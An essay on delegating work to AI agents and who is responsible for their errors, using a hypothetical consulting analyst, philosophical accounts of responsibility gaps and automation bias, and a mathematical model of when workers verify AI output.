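# Delegating Work to AI and Responsibility for the Result

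## What it means to hand work to an AI and to be responsible for the result

Delegating work to AI means giving a task to an AI system and using what it produces. In the fullest case, a person describes a piece of work, an AI agent completes it, and the person delivers the result under their own name. An AI agent is software that runs on a language model, plans its own steps and uses tools such as a browser or a spreadsheet. Handing over the labour while still delivering the result can be called effort offloading. People disagree about whether responsibility shrinks along with the labour, partly because the word "responsibility" has several meanings.

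A hypothetical analyst at a consulting firm has a client who wants to know whether to build a second warehouse. She gives an AI agent the client's files and a paragraph of instructions. Forty minutes later she has a thirty-page report with charts, references and a recommendation to build. She skims it, finds that it reads well, corrects a heading and signs. The recommendation rests on one figure on page 19, which puts growth in demand at 8 percent a year, but the source for that figure gives 3 percent. The client builds the warehouse, and it stands half empty. The wrong figure is a silent defect, an error that passes the visible checks and that people find only if they look closer, in this case by opening the source.

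### The senses of "responsible"

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the meanings of "responsibility" in cases that involve AI, starting from a list by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The most general meaning is being a cause of the outcome. Under the paper's suggested test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The analyst's signature meets this test because the report would not have gone out without it, but the agent's false figure and the client's decision to build meet it too. Very little follows from being a cause in this sense. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may well not be to blame for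 it.

Having a duty is different, because the duty existed before anything went wrong. The analyst's job gave her tasks, such as delivering the report by Friday, and moral and legal duties, such as taking reasonable care that the client could rely on what she signed. On Porter and colleagues' account, the agent also had a task but had no duties, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. They reason that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does; other philosophers reach the same conclusion because it lacks consciousness or understanding. Porter and colleagues also say that people given a duty must be able to carry it out with the support available, and that it must not conflict with their other tasks. If the firm gave the analyst an hour for the whole job, she has a complaint against it.

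She is also answerable, meaning that others can legitimately demand that she explain and justify what she did. When the client calls to ask where the 8 percent came from, she can't just refer the client to the software. She can be answerable without being at fault. If the published source had misprinted the number, she would still owe the client an explanation, and that explanation would probably clear her.

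According to Porter and colleagues, a person deserves blame for an outcome only if it is attributable to them and they fell short of a duty or of the care that people can expect from one another. Moral responsibility, as philosophers mostly use the term, includes both. A morally responsible person can fittingly be praised, blamed or called on to give reasons.

Some philosophers call the blame-related part "accountability", which can be confused with the institutional meaning of the word. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defined institutional accountability, with European Union officials in mind, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can question them and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insisted on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only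 supplying information. The analyst's forums might be her manager, a professional body or a court. If no such forum existed, she would not be accountable in this sense, but she would be just as blameworthy.

Finally, liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or be penalised for it. Under the common law of negligence, the client would have to show that the analyst owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss within the duty's scope. An employer is often vicariously liable for an employee's wrongs, so the firm may have to pay for the warehouse even if its managers did nothing wrong.

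### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have influenced the outcome (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, what was at stake (the knowledge, or "epistemic", condition).

Control seems easy to establish in the analyst's case. She did not compose the sentences, but she decided what went out under her name, nobody forced her to sign, and she could easily have checked the source. Philosophers disagree about what control requires. On one traditional view, the person must have been able to do otherwise. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, require only that the action come from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons, even if the person could not have done otherwise. The analyst meets both standards. It is harder to say whether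 a reviewer who has to approve sixty reports a day meets them.

The analyst will try to excuse herself by saying she did not know the figure was false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), discussions of what a person must know to be responsible usually ask whether they were aware of what they were doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives. The analyst knew that she was signing a report, that a client would act on it and that she could have checked it. Most philosophers think ignorance does not fully excuse a person who is at fault for being ignorant. The philosopher Holly Smith coined the term "benighting act" for the earlier act or omission that leaves someone unaware that what they do next is wrong. The encyclopedia's example is a fitness-centre employee who throws away the operating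 booklet unread, later mistakes a wall button for a light switch, and starts a treadmill with a woman standing on it. Skimming the report was also a benighting act, because it left the analyst unaware that signing it was wrong.

A serious objection from Michael Zimmerman and other volitionists is that blame for the benighting act must meet the same test as blame for anything else. The analyst would be culpable for skimming only if she was aware, while she skimmed, that she ought to be checking. If that never occurred to her, we have to look for an earlier moment when she was culpable, and there may not be one. On this view, long habit with a tool that usually works would be a fairly good excuse.

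Critics reply that this excuses far too many people. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy even though she wasn't thinking of the allergy. A person could also escape blame by deliberately not thinking about the risks. These critics hold that a belief can be enough for blame even if the person isn't thinking about it at the time. Their position seems better in the analyst's case, because she would have said, if asked, that AI systems sometimes get figures wrong. She also need not have foreseen this particular error, since many philosophers require only that a harm of that general kind was reasonably foreseeable.

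### From suggestions to finished work

Ten years ago no tool would have put the analyst in this position. The change is easiest to follow in software development, where *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) divides it into six levels. At the lowest level, autocomplete suggests the next few words or lines of code, and the developer judges every suggestion before it goes in. Near the top, an agent plans, writes, tests and submits a change by itself, and the developer reviews only the finished result. The same product can operate at different levels depending on whether its user asks to approve each change. According to *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), tools went from completing words to working autonomously across whole code repositories in roughly three years.

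AI agents now produce finished work in bulk. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that five leading agents wrote over six months. In an extreme case recounted in *Vibe Coding* (2026), one developer described running about a hundred agents on a single codebase without stopping to read the code. Few people work like that, but work in general is moving in that direction. Kolt's law review article *Governing AI Agents* (2026) contrasts "copilots", which produce content on request, with "autopilots", which pursue a goal on the user's behalf.

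A copilot would have suggested the 8 percent figure on page 19 while the analyst was writing that sentence, and she could have accepted or rejected it then. She might have accepted it anyway. With an agent, she sees the figure, if at all, in the middle of a polished document whose other figures are right.

The human still has to specify the work at the start and check at the end whether the output is correct, which takes more than a skim. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives a simple mathematical model of this effort. Let H be the human effort a task needs, E the size of the task, ν the share of it that is novel and so needs human specification, and c the cost of reviewing each unit of output. For routine work that a computer can check automatically, such as a simple bug fix with tests, H stays roughly constant however large the task. A standard report is also routine, but its correctness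 can't be tested automatically, so H grows as c × E. For work that is both novel and hard to check, such as frontier research or product strategy, H grows as (ν + c) × E. Under this model, a sixty-page report takes twice as much reviewing as a thirty-page one, no matter how fast the agent wrote it.

The task needs that effort, but the formula does not ensure that anyone makes it. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, warns that people who offload work tend to disengage from the output, and recommends selective checks, at least on a sample. This advice is sensible, but its value depends on what goes into the sample. If the analyst's report contains sixty figures and she checks ten at random, she has a one-in-six chance of finding the false one. She does far better by checking the figure the recommendation rests on, though identifying it takes some understanding of the argument. People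 who check one kind of work carefully may also not check another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. These figures are self-reported, and they do not show how many of the actions approved this way were harmful.

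### An agent is not a subordinate

One could reply that none of this is new. Partners in consulting firms have long signed reports that juniors drafted, and nobody expects a partner to redo every calculation.

Others can also hold the junior to account, however. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe what the law expects of a human agent, meaning a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal. The agent consents to the role and owes duties of loyalty and care. An agent who oversteps may lose pay or have to honour an unauthorised deal personally. An agent who commits a tort, a civil wrong, is liable for it whether or not the principal is also liable (Open Casebook, *Tort Liability*, 2025). Software does not consent to the role and has nothing to lose. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*,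 stresses that a person tempted to take a shortcut knows beforehand that they may suffer for it later, and that this knowledge influences the decision. After an AI system errs, engineers may adjust or withdraw it, but the sanctions fall on the people and organisations around it.

Kolt adds that the usual remedies for bad delegation, bonuses and penalties, address disloyalty, which is the typical worry about human agents, while the problem with AI agents is often incompetence. The false growth figure fits that description, since nobody stood to gain from it.

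This contrast is about who bears the consequences and has little to do with who does better work. DeBardeleben grants that many AI systems will outperform many people. Desai and Riedl think software is in one respect easier to govern than a human agent, because its designers can require it to report information to the user and leave it little room to disobey, while a person can keep quiet. The agent may well have been more accurate than the junior would have been. But if a junior had copied the number wrongly, there would have been a second person to question and perhaps to blame. With the agent, the candidates for blame are the analyst, her firm and possibly the company that made the tool. Or the case may leave what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody meets the conditions for being responsible.

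Writers on AI disagree about whether "delegation" includes a transfer of responsibility. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the transfer of authority to carry out a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability in its definition, and allows either party to be a person or an AI system. Porter and colleagues consider it illegitimate to talk of transferring moral duties to an AI system, and suspect that such talk can be a way of dodging those duties. A definition cannot settle whether responsibility is transferred. The term "effort offloading" has the advantage of assuming only that the labour has moved.

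### Three questions

Whether delegation reduces the analyst's responsibility is really three questions:

1. Does it reduce what she owes, such as care before signing and an honest explanation afterwards?
2. Does it reduce what courts, professional bodies and employers hold her to?
3. Does it change what she feels and does, including how hard she checks and how far she regards the mistake as hers?

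Philosophical argument bears mainly on what the analyst owes, rules and rulings on what institutions demand, and experiments and workplace studies on how people behave. An answer to one of these questions usually doesn't answer the others. The analyst still has a duty to her client even if her firm has no policy on AI. A court may hold a person to a sign-off, the formal act of vouching for a piece of work, even if that person had no real chance to examine the work, but the ruling would not show that they deserved blame. The analyst may think of the error as the AI's, but that doesn't settle whether she is responsible for it. And proving that she ought to have opened the source doesn't make the next analyst open it, because people readily become less watchful of a machine that has usually been right.

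The questions are connected because people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do. Evidence about what people catch under ordinary deadlines is therefore relevant to what anyone can fairly ask of them. If hardly any competent analyst would find the figure on page 19 in the time the firm allows, much of the blame shifts from the analyst to the firm that set the deadline, though the client's claim for its losses could be unaffected.

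## Can responsibility pass to an AI tool, or disappear?

When the analyst tells her client that the AI got the figure wrong, she may mean that the tool is responsible for the mistake, or that nobody is. The usual argument against making the tool responsible has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Something can take on responsibility for a piece of work only if it can answer for its conduct and bear the consequences.
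2. An AI tool can do neither.
3. Therefore an AI tool can't take on responsibility for a piece of work.
4. Therefore handing a task to an AI tool moves the labour and leaves the responsibility where it was.

A popular version of this argument comes from a page attributed to a 1979 internal IBM training course. It says a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". The page's origin is uncertain. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes the image first appeared online in a February 2017 tweet, whose author said it came from the training. Someone apparently found the page among their father's work documents, a flood destroyed it in 2019, and the IBM archives could not find a copy.

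The argument doesn't depend on who wrote the page. But the page's conclusion goes further than step 4, because it forbids a whole class of decisions. A firm could also easily comply in name only, by letting software make every decision and having a manager sign each one.

Bach, Bach and Bolton (2026), in *Principles of Responsible Work*, a statement from the software-testing company Satisfice, apply similar reasoning to AI agents. They hold that children and tools lack the capacity to bear responsibility, so nobody can delegate it to an AI system. In their view, an agent's operator is always responsible for its behaviour, even when not watching it. They would say the same of highly reliable AI, because they are asking who will put things right after a failure.

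In *Responsibility is the Human Moat*, Bach (2026) explains capacity with an episode from his own life. He left school at 16 to program video games but was too young to enter into a binding contract, so he became an "emancipated minor" under California law, a status that has no equivalent for an AI tool.

The example also shows that legal capacity depends partly on what the law grants, since Bach was no more mature the day after his emancipation than the day before. A legislature could one day let people sue an AI system that carried its own insurance, and the client might then recover the cost of the warehouse from the policy. That would weaken premise 2 as a claim about liability, but it would not make the system a fitting target for blame.

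### Can a machine be accountable?

In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Andy Masley says he thinks the IBM page is basically wrong. People can watch a computer all day, open it up, reprogram it or replace every copy at once, but it would be monstrous to do the same to employees. Masley grants that nobody can socially punish a computer, but he sees punishment only as a way to improve behaviour, and often a poor one. His example is a driverless Waymo car that ran over a cat in San Francisco. The brand was on the car, so people knew which company to complain to, whereas a human driver can speed away. He roughly estimates that human drivers run over 75 to 150 times as many animals as Waymo cars do over the same distance.

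Masley is probably right that correcting a machine prevents more accidents than shaming a person. But people do the monitoring and correcting, and in his example the complaints go to a company. Being correctable also isn't enough to make something accountable, since a thermostat can be corrected but isn't accountable for a cold room. The analyst's client wants an explanation and perhaps money, and a better model next month would provide neither. Correction also depends on somebody noticing the error, and although a dead cat is hard to miss, nobody may ever connect a half-empty warehouse with a figure on page 19.

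Some philosophers also deny that good results are all that matters. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when a person's life or liberty is at stake, a decision by a non-human can be unjust even if human experts agree with it, because respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision. That reasoning might apply to a prison sentence, but it has little bearing on decisions about running a warehouse.

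Premise 2 also includes the claim that a tool cannot answer for its conduct. An AI agent will produce an explanation if the client asks where the 8 percent came from, but a commenter on Masley's post objected that the explanation may be plausible but unconnected to the computation that produced the result, whereas a person's memory, even if partly reconstructed, rests on thinking that took place. This is a difference of degree, since people also invent reasons after the fact.

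A stronger reason is that answering for a result involves making commitments. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* starts from the idea that statements and promises create commitments to particular people, and identifies a new kind of responsibility gap when a chatbot makes them. If the client had got the growth figure directly from a chatbot, it would be unclear who had vouched for it. The analyst's signature removes that doubt, because she presented the figure to the client as her own.

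### What the argument leaves open

Premises 1 and 2 support step 3, that the tool does not acquire the responsibility, but not the last part of step 4, that the responsibility stays where it was. Suppose a driver's brakes fail without warning the day after a mechanic passed them, causing a collision. The driver is not to blame, and neither are the brakes, so a person can be free of blame without that blame having passed to anything else.

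To reach step 4 we need another premise, for instance that using an AI tool never deprives a person of the control and knowledge that responsibility requires. Bach and his co-authors don't argue for this, but rely on the principle that somebody in a business must be responsible for whatever tools it uses. That is a sensible way to run a business, but the duty it gives the operator to look after a tool doesn't make the operator blameworthy for everything that goes wrong with it.

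Their own conditions are also hard to reconcile with the word "always". They say that a sleep-deprived airline pilot may lack the capacity to bear responsibility. They also warn that an operator without real power to reject the AI's work becomes a scapegoat, or what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they barely controlled.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

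Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody has enough control over some machines to be responsible for what they do. With an ordinary machine, he argues, the operator learns from the manual what the machine will do. This transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, who accepts responsibility by switching the machine on. Similarly, a person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down the house during normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because people don't expect candles to explode.

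An operator with less control has less responsibility. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss as an accident.

He then supposes that the vehicle learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each crossing was, and steers by comparing new ground with old. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was suitable and correctly built, and that the decision was based on experience the vehicle gathered after landing.

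In Matthias's history of programming, the maker loses control by degrees:

- In a conventional program, the programmer writes every line and can find and fix every error.
- An expert system draws its own conclusions, but from rules that people can still read and correct.
- A neural network has no readable rules, so people can learn what is in it only by testing it.
- A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes in order to improve.
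- In genetic programming, a simulated evolution writes the program itself.
- An autonomous agent acts out of its maker's sight, and the maker may hear of a fault only much later.

He thinks supervision by the user doesn't fill the gap when the machine has better information than the user, works too fast to follow, or costs too much to supervise. He also thinks society won't give up such machines. He concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them, and that blaming someone anyway would be unjust.

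The agent that wrote the warehouse report fits part of this description. It runs on a neural network, and no programmer wrote a rule that turned 3 percent into 8. But unlike the Mars technician, the analyst could review the finished report before it could do any harm, and she had until her deadline to do so.

In a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considers having a human check the machine. He rejects this "trivial solution" because the machine is meant for places with no expert, and nobody would need it if every machine could have an expert to control it. This argument is too hasty for office work. Opening a source takes a minute and writing a report takes days, so a tool plus a checker can still save a great deal of time.

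The saving does shrink as the checking grows. Bach and his co-authors describe a paradox in which using AI responsibly takes time, but AI has to save time to count as productive, so employers end up rewarding people who use it irresponsibly. This pressure is real, but it differs from the Mars technician's predicament. If high cost were enough to make supervision "impossible", a firm could excuse itself by cutting the budget for checking.

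*Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) summarises another reply, from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A military commander may have no control over a particular harm that an autonomous weapon causes, but controls the risk of such harm by deciding whether to use the weapon. Matthias had dismissed statistical knowledge of risk because knowing how often elevators perform well does not rule out an error. But people are responsible for taking risks without guarantees all the time. The analyst could not predict which figure would be wrong, but she had a good deal of control over the chance that a wrong figure would reach her client.

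### Tracing the fault back

When someone loses control, philosophers often trace responsibility to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he hits someone, but he was able to decide not to drink before driving. Nobody directly controlled the agent as it wrote "8 percent", but the analyst chose to give it the job, to skim its output and to sign. She is most easily blamed for signing, because by then the source was available and her judgment was unimpaired.

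Tracing works less well if the person never made a clear choice. If the firm adopted the tool, set the deadline and told its staff that a quick read was enough, much of the fault traces to whoever made those decisions. Volitionists such as Michael Zimmerman would also accept tracing here only if the analyst knew, as she skimmed, that she ought to be checking.

Luck raises a separate problem. Suppose a colleague of the analyst skims an equally long report that happens to contain no errors. Both made the same careless choice, so if blame depends on the choice, they deserve the same blame. Yet only the analyst has a client with a half-empty warehouse, and she seems to owe that client more than her colleague does.

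One way to explain the difference is to treat the harmful outcome as something the analyst did unintentionally. People are responsible for many things they never meant to do. Someone who reverses into a neighbour's wall has damaged it, and it's no defence that they didn't intend or predict the damage. In the same way, the analyst misinformed her client. On this view, her responsibility doesn't depend on whether anyone could control the AI's inner workings, just as a driver's responsibility doesn't depend on controlling the inner workings of the car.

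This works for a report that she read, however briefly, and delivered, but it works less well as the agent does more by itself. If the agent had emailed the client's files to a competitor without being asked, it would be hard to call that "something the analyst did". Unintentional harms are also often excusable when the person took proper care, so we still need to know how much care she owed.

### Answerable without being at fault

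Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, defends a kind of responsibility that survives even if the person took every care. He calls it "strict moral answerability". On his account, two conditions are together enough to make a person answerable for a harm:

- **Causation:** the person caused the harm or contributed to it.
- **Obligation:** the person already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

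A person can be answerable without being at fault. Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has not been negligent runs over and kills a child through sheer bad luck. He is answerable because he caused the death and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against accidents. The parents may demand that he explain what happened and assure them that he took care. His answer may be little more than that he did his best and failed. This differs from strict liability in law, where proof of care makes no difference. The driver can escape blame by showing that he was careful, but he still owes the parents an answer.

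Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after we fail to act on it. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today as planned has a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Kiener argues that after an accident, part of the next best thing is to answer to the people harmed, and that a driver who dismissed the death as bad luck would wrong them again. He presents this as the best explanation of such cases but grants that the argument isn't conclusive. Some philosophers reject the conclusion. David Shoemaker, for example, thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the lorry driver's accident doesn't reflect his.

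Kiener's explanation captures a difference between the driver and a bystander that ordinary sympathy leaves out. A bystander who walked away from the dying child would also be callous, but the parents can ask the driver, and not the bystander, to account for how the lorry was moving.

Using AI means that more people contribute to the result. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer, Carol, writes software that speeds a self-driving car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. The car's owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes because of the software and the tyres together; neither alone would have caused it. Kiener holds both people answerable for the whole crash. He cites Zimmerman's remark that responsibility is not like a pie, where each slice gets smaller as more people share it. Someone who contributed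 more may have a stronger obligation to answer, or be the right person to approach first, but someone who contributed little is still answerable.

Testers, designers, regulators and executives may be responsible too. Kiener therefore thinks that AI produces an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap. This abundance is a problem because nobody can hold all these people to account in practice, and picking out a few would be arbitrary.

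On this view, the analyst is clearly answerable, however carefully she checked. The dilemma is milder for her than in the car crash, because the client has a reason to turn first to the person who signed.

Matthias said that calling someone responsible can mean either that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs or that they are open to reactions such as resentment and praise. So it is only partly fair for a defender of the gap to object that Kiener has changed the subject from blame to explanation. Matthias thought both kinds of responsibility required control, but Kiener's lorry driver is a good reason to doubt that explanation does. Kiener leaves the question of blame open until an inquiry finds fault. He also suggests that a fair system of answering might remove the need for other kinds of responsibility. This is harder to accept, because a client who learns that the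 analyst never opened the source has a grievance, and the analyst's explanation makes it worse.

### Many hands and an old dispute

People worried about the problem of many hands long before AI. When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to find anyone who did enough to be responsible for it, and each can point to the others. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap reduces to either this problem or the problem of collective agency, depending on how we understand the AI's agency. If the gap is a problem of many hands, we look to those behind the report: the analyst, the manager who set her deadline, whoever chose the tool, and the company that made it. If it is a problem of collective agency, the firm itself might be responsible even though no single employee is.

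If the problem does reduce to one of many hands, that is fairly good news, because organisations already have ways of dealing with it, such as deciding beforehand who checks what. The reduction also helps to explain why the warehouse case is easier than most, since one of the people involved controlled what was written.

Oimann and Tollon also doubt that the problem is new. They trace the disagreement over responsibility gaps to an older one about which comes first, being responsible or holding people responsible. On one view, people are responsible because of facts about them, such as whether they had control, and our reactions at best track those facts. On the other view, practices such as resentment and forgiveness make people responsible, provided the reactions are fitting. This second view goes back to Peter Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment".

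Oimann and Tollon sorted seven authors by the language those authors use. The two who believe in a responsibility gap, Robert Sparrow and Heather Roff, both start from capacities such as autonomy and control. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from the practice of holding people responsible and also believes in a gap. The sample is small, and the sorting helps to explain why the two camps talk past each other but doesn't show which is right.

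The dispute does bear on whether delegation reduces responsibility. If responsibility depends on our practices, widespread acceptance of "the AI did it" as an excuse might gradually make it a good one, whereas that acceptance makes no difference if responsibility depends on the analyst's control and knowledge. A defender of the practice-first view would reply that the habit of accepting the excuse could itself be unfitting, just as a habit of blaming small children would be. But then something other than the habit has to explain why, such as what the analyst was able to check.

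### Taking responsibility at will

If so many people are answerable that the client doesn't know whom to ask, perhaps one of them can volunteer to answer. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, asks whether people can become responsible for harm from AI by saying so, as they give consent by saying so. He rejects Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that a military commander can and must accept in advance liability to blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does. He defends the narrower claim that people can make themselves answerable for the harm, before or after it happens. He acknowledges that even this may have a limited effect.

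Critics object that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener replied in a 2024 article that if many people are already strictly answerable, the volunteer creates no new responsibility. Instead, she gives the others permission to direct their questions to her, so it is no longer unfair to single her out.

When a senior partner tells the client, "This one is on me," she seems to take on some responsibility but not the blame. The client can now fairly question her, and she can promise to pay, but her words don't make her the person who skipped the check. If people could become blameworthy by agreement, a firm could hire someone to deserve the blame for its employees' mistakes.

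A signature can serve a similar purpose in advance by telling the client whom to ask. People can also limit the responsibility they take on. Bach and his co-authors hold that a person can take, share, decline or delegate responsibility under a clear and reasonable protocol. They see no need to tell clients about responsible AI use, but they say that someone who can't assure the quality of AI work should warn the client. If the analyst had written, "I have not checked the growth figures against their sources," and the client had accepted the report on those terms, she would have owed the client less checking. A vague disclaimer under a confident recommendation to build would not have had the same effect.

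### When vigilance lapses unnoticed

The analyst who skimmed the report is easier to sympathize with if she has used the agent for a year. At first she opened every source, but the sources were always right, so she gradually opened fewer without ever deciding to stop. This is automation complacency, the reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually worked. *The perfect technological storm* describes a similar state, "moral complacency", in which intelligent machines lead people to abdicate responsibility for decisions.

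*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) provides a way to judge the analyst. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of searching for evidence or weighing it oneself. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. Jovchevski and his colleagues regard this as negligence, and in high-stakes work as a culpable failure of care, because the person had access to the evidence, had a duty that came with the role, and ought to have known better. The analyst's stakes were financial, but a client was about to spend a great deal of money based on what she said.

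Their definition of "accessible" protects some people from the charge of automation bias. Evidence is accessible if a person with the expertise the role calls for could, with optimal effort, recognise that it contradicts the machine. It is not accessible if the workload or the design of the system makes checking take unreasonable time or effort. The source for the growth figure was accessible to an analyst with a free afternoon. It might not be accessible to a reviewer who has to approve sixty reports by evening, and in that case the reviewer's mistake isn't automation bias.

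In strong automation bias, a person looks at the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows the system's data contain too few gig workers, but defers to it because it has usually been accurate. The analyst would do the same if she opened the source, saw 3 percent, and left the agent's 8 percent in place because she assumed there was a good reason for it.

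Deference can be reasonable when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at something they can't check themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues object that in cases like the loan officer's, deference interferes with the person's autonomy and with the duty to exercise human judgment. Deference also seems the worse failing in the analyst's case, because she would have known of the conflict and given her client the figure without disclosing it.

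Calling the complacent analyst negligent assumes that people can be blameworthy for failures they don't notice. Most of us accept this for drivers who fall asleep. Nobody notices the moment of falling asleep, but drivers usually feel drowsy first and can pull over. Complacency may come with no such warning. To the analyst, reviewing the hundredth report may feel just as careful as reviewing the first. Telling her to stay vigilant is not much use, since she believes she already is.

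She could have taken precautions at the start, though, such as making it a rule to open the source for any figure that a recommendation depends on. She is to blame for not adopting some such rule if she knew that people become less careful with reliable machines, and less to blame if nobody had told her and her own experience gave her no reason to suspect it. A firm that introduced the tool across a whole department had more reason to find this out, and more power to build the check into everyone's work.

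### Where the verdicts differ

The positions mostly agree about the analyst who skims and signs, but they differ when the facts change. In one case, she checks everything carefully, but the agent has made an error that no reasonable check would catch. In another, she has to approve sixty reports a day and has no power to refuse.

| Position | She skims and signs | She checks with care and misses an undetectable error | She must approve sixty reports a day |
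|---|---|---|---|
| Bach and colleagues | Responsible as the operator | Responsible as the operator | Nominally responsible, but a scapegoat |
| Matthias | Responsible, since she could have checked | Nobody is responsible if nobody had enough control | Nobody is responsible if supervision is impossible |
| Tracing | To blame for signing unchecked work | Not to blame | The fault lies with whoever set the quota |
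| Volitionists | To blame only if aware that she ought to check | Not to blame | Not to blame |
| Kiener | Answerable, and an inquiry would find fault | Answerable, but not to blame | Answerable, as are her managers |
| Jovchevski and colleagues | Negligent | Not negligent, since no accessible evidence contradicted the agent | Outside automation bias |

The disagreement over the undetectable error is partly about words. No position in the table requires blaming her for it. But according to Kiener, the client can still expect an explanation from her, and according to Satisfice, a remedy. A client would probably agree that she should do something. Matthias's readiness to treat such losses as accidents is more suitable for a vehicle on Mars than for a report that someone sold.

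At sixty reports a day, Matthias's view conflicts with tracing. Matthias would find a gap if nobody could supervise the agent at that pace, but somebody chose that pace. If a manager knew, or should have known, that nobody can check sixty reports in a day, the manager had the control and knowledge that the reviewer lacked. There would be a real gap only if nobody in the firm could have foreseen or reduced the risk, and few firms that hand their reports to an AI agent could honestly claim that.

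## A model of when a worker checks AI output

The analyst who skimmed her report may have been careless, or a year of correct figures may have made her too trusting. She may also have judged, correctly, that checking was not worth the effort to her. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) mathematically models a worker who reasons this way. This worker knows exactly how reliable the AI is and does not over-trust it. Under some conditions the worker still hands over the whole task and checks nothing, even though the employer would have been better off if the worker had never used the AI.

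### What the worker chooses

The worker has one task, which comes out either right or wrong. They choose the probability d of handing the task to the AI and the effort s they spend verifying its output, both between 0 and 1. If they find an error, they throw the output away and do the task by hand.

The probability that the final result is correct is:

p = (1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

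The three terms are the three routes to a correct result: the worker does the task and gets it right, the AI gets it right, or the AI gets it wrong and the worker catches the error and then succeeds by hand. The worker's cost has matching parts:

cost = (1 − d) × C_w + d × [C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C_w]

The worker and the institution, meaning the employer, then value the outcome differently:

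Worker's utility = b_W × p − ℓ_W × (1 − p) − cost

Institution's utility = b_I × p − ℓ_I × (1 − p) − ξ × cost

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p_w, p_a | Chance that the worker, or the AI, gets the task right alone | 0.75, 0.65 |
| φ(s) | Share of AI errors the worker catches with effort s | 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) |
| α | Verification reliability: how good the worker is at finding AI errors | 1 or 0.15 |
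| C_w | Worker's cost of doing the task by hand | 2.5 |
| C_a | Cost of running the AI | 0 |
| C_v(s) | Cost of verifying with effort s | s |
| b_W, ℓ_W | Worker's gain from success and loss from failure | 8, 6 |
| b_I, ℓ_I | Institution's gain from success and loss from failure | 14, 12 |
| ξ | Weight the institution gives to the worker's costs | 0.3 |

The worker chooses d and s to maximize the first utility, and the institution receives the second utility that results from those choices. Huang and colleagues call the second utility "worker quality", though it measures the output's value to the institution, not the worker's skill.

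Under the formula for φ, checking has diminishing returns because the first few minutes catch the easiest errors. At full effort, a worker with reliability 1 (the strong checker) catches two-thirds of the AI's errors, and a worker with reliability 0.15 (the weak checker) catches 23%.

### A worked example

The values in the table are the paper's defaults, except for the manual cost of 2.5 and the two levels of reliability, which are choices within the paper's range. The results below for particular workers are this reference's own calculations from the model. The units are arbitrary, so a worker's values can't be compared with an institution's.

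Doing the task by hand gives the worker 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0, and the institution 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75. The other rows use the same calculation.

| What the worker does | Effort | AI errors caught | Correct results | Worker's utility | Institution's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | none | none | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegates, checks nothing | 0 | 0% | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
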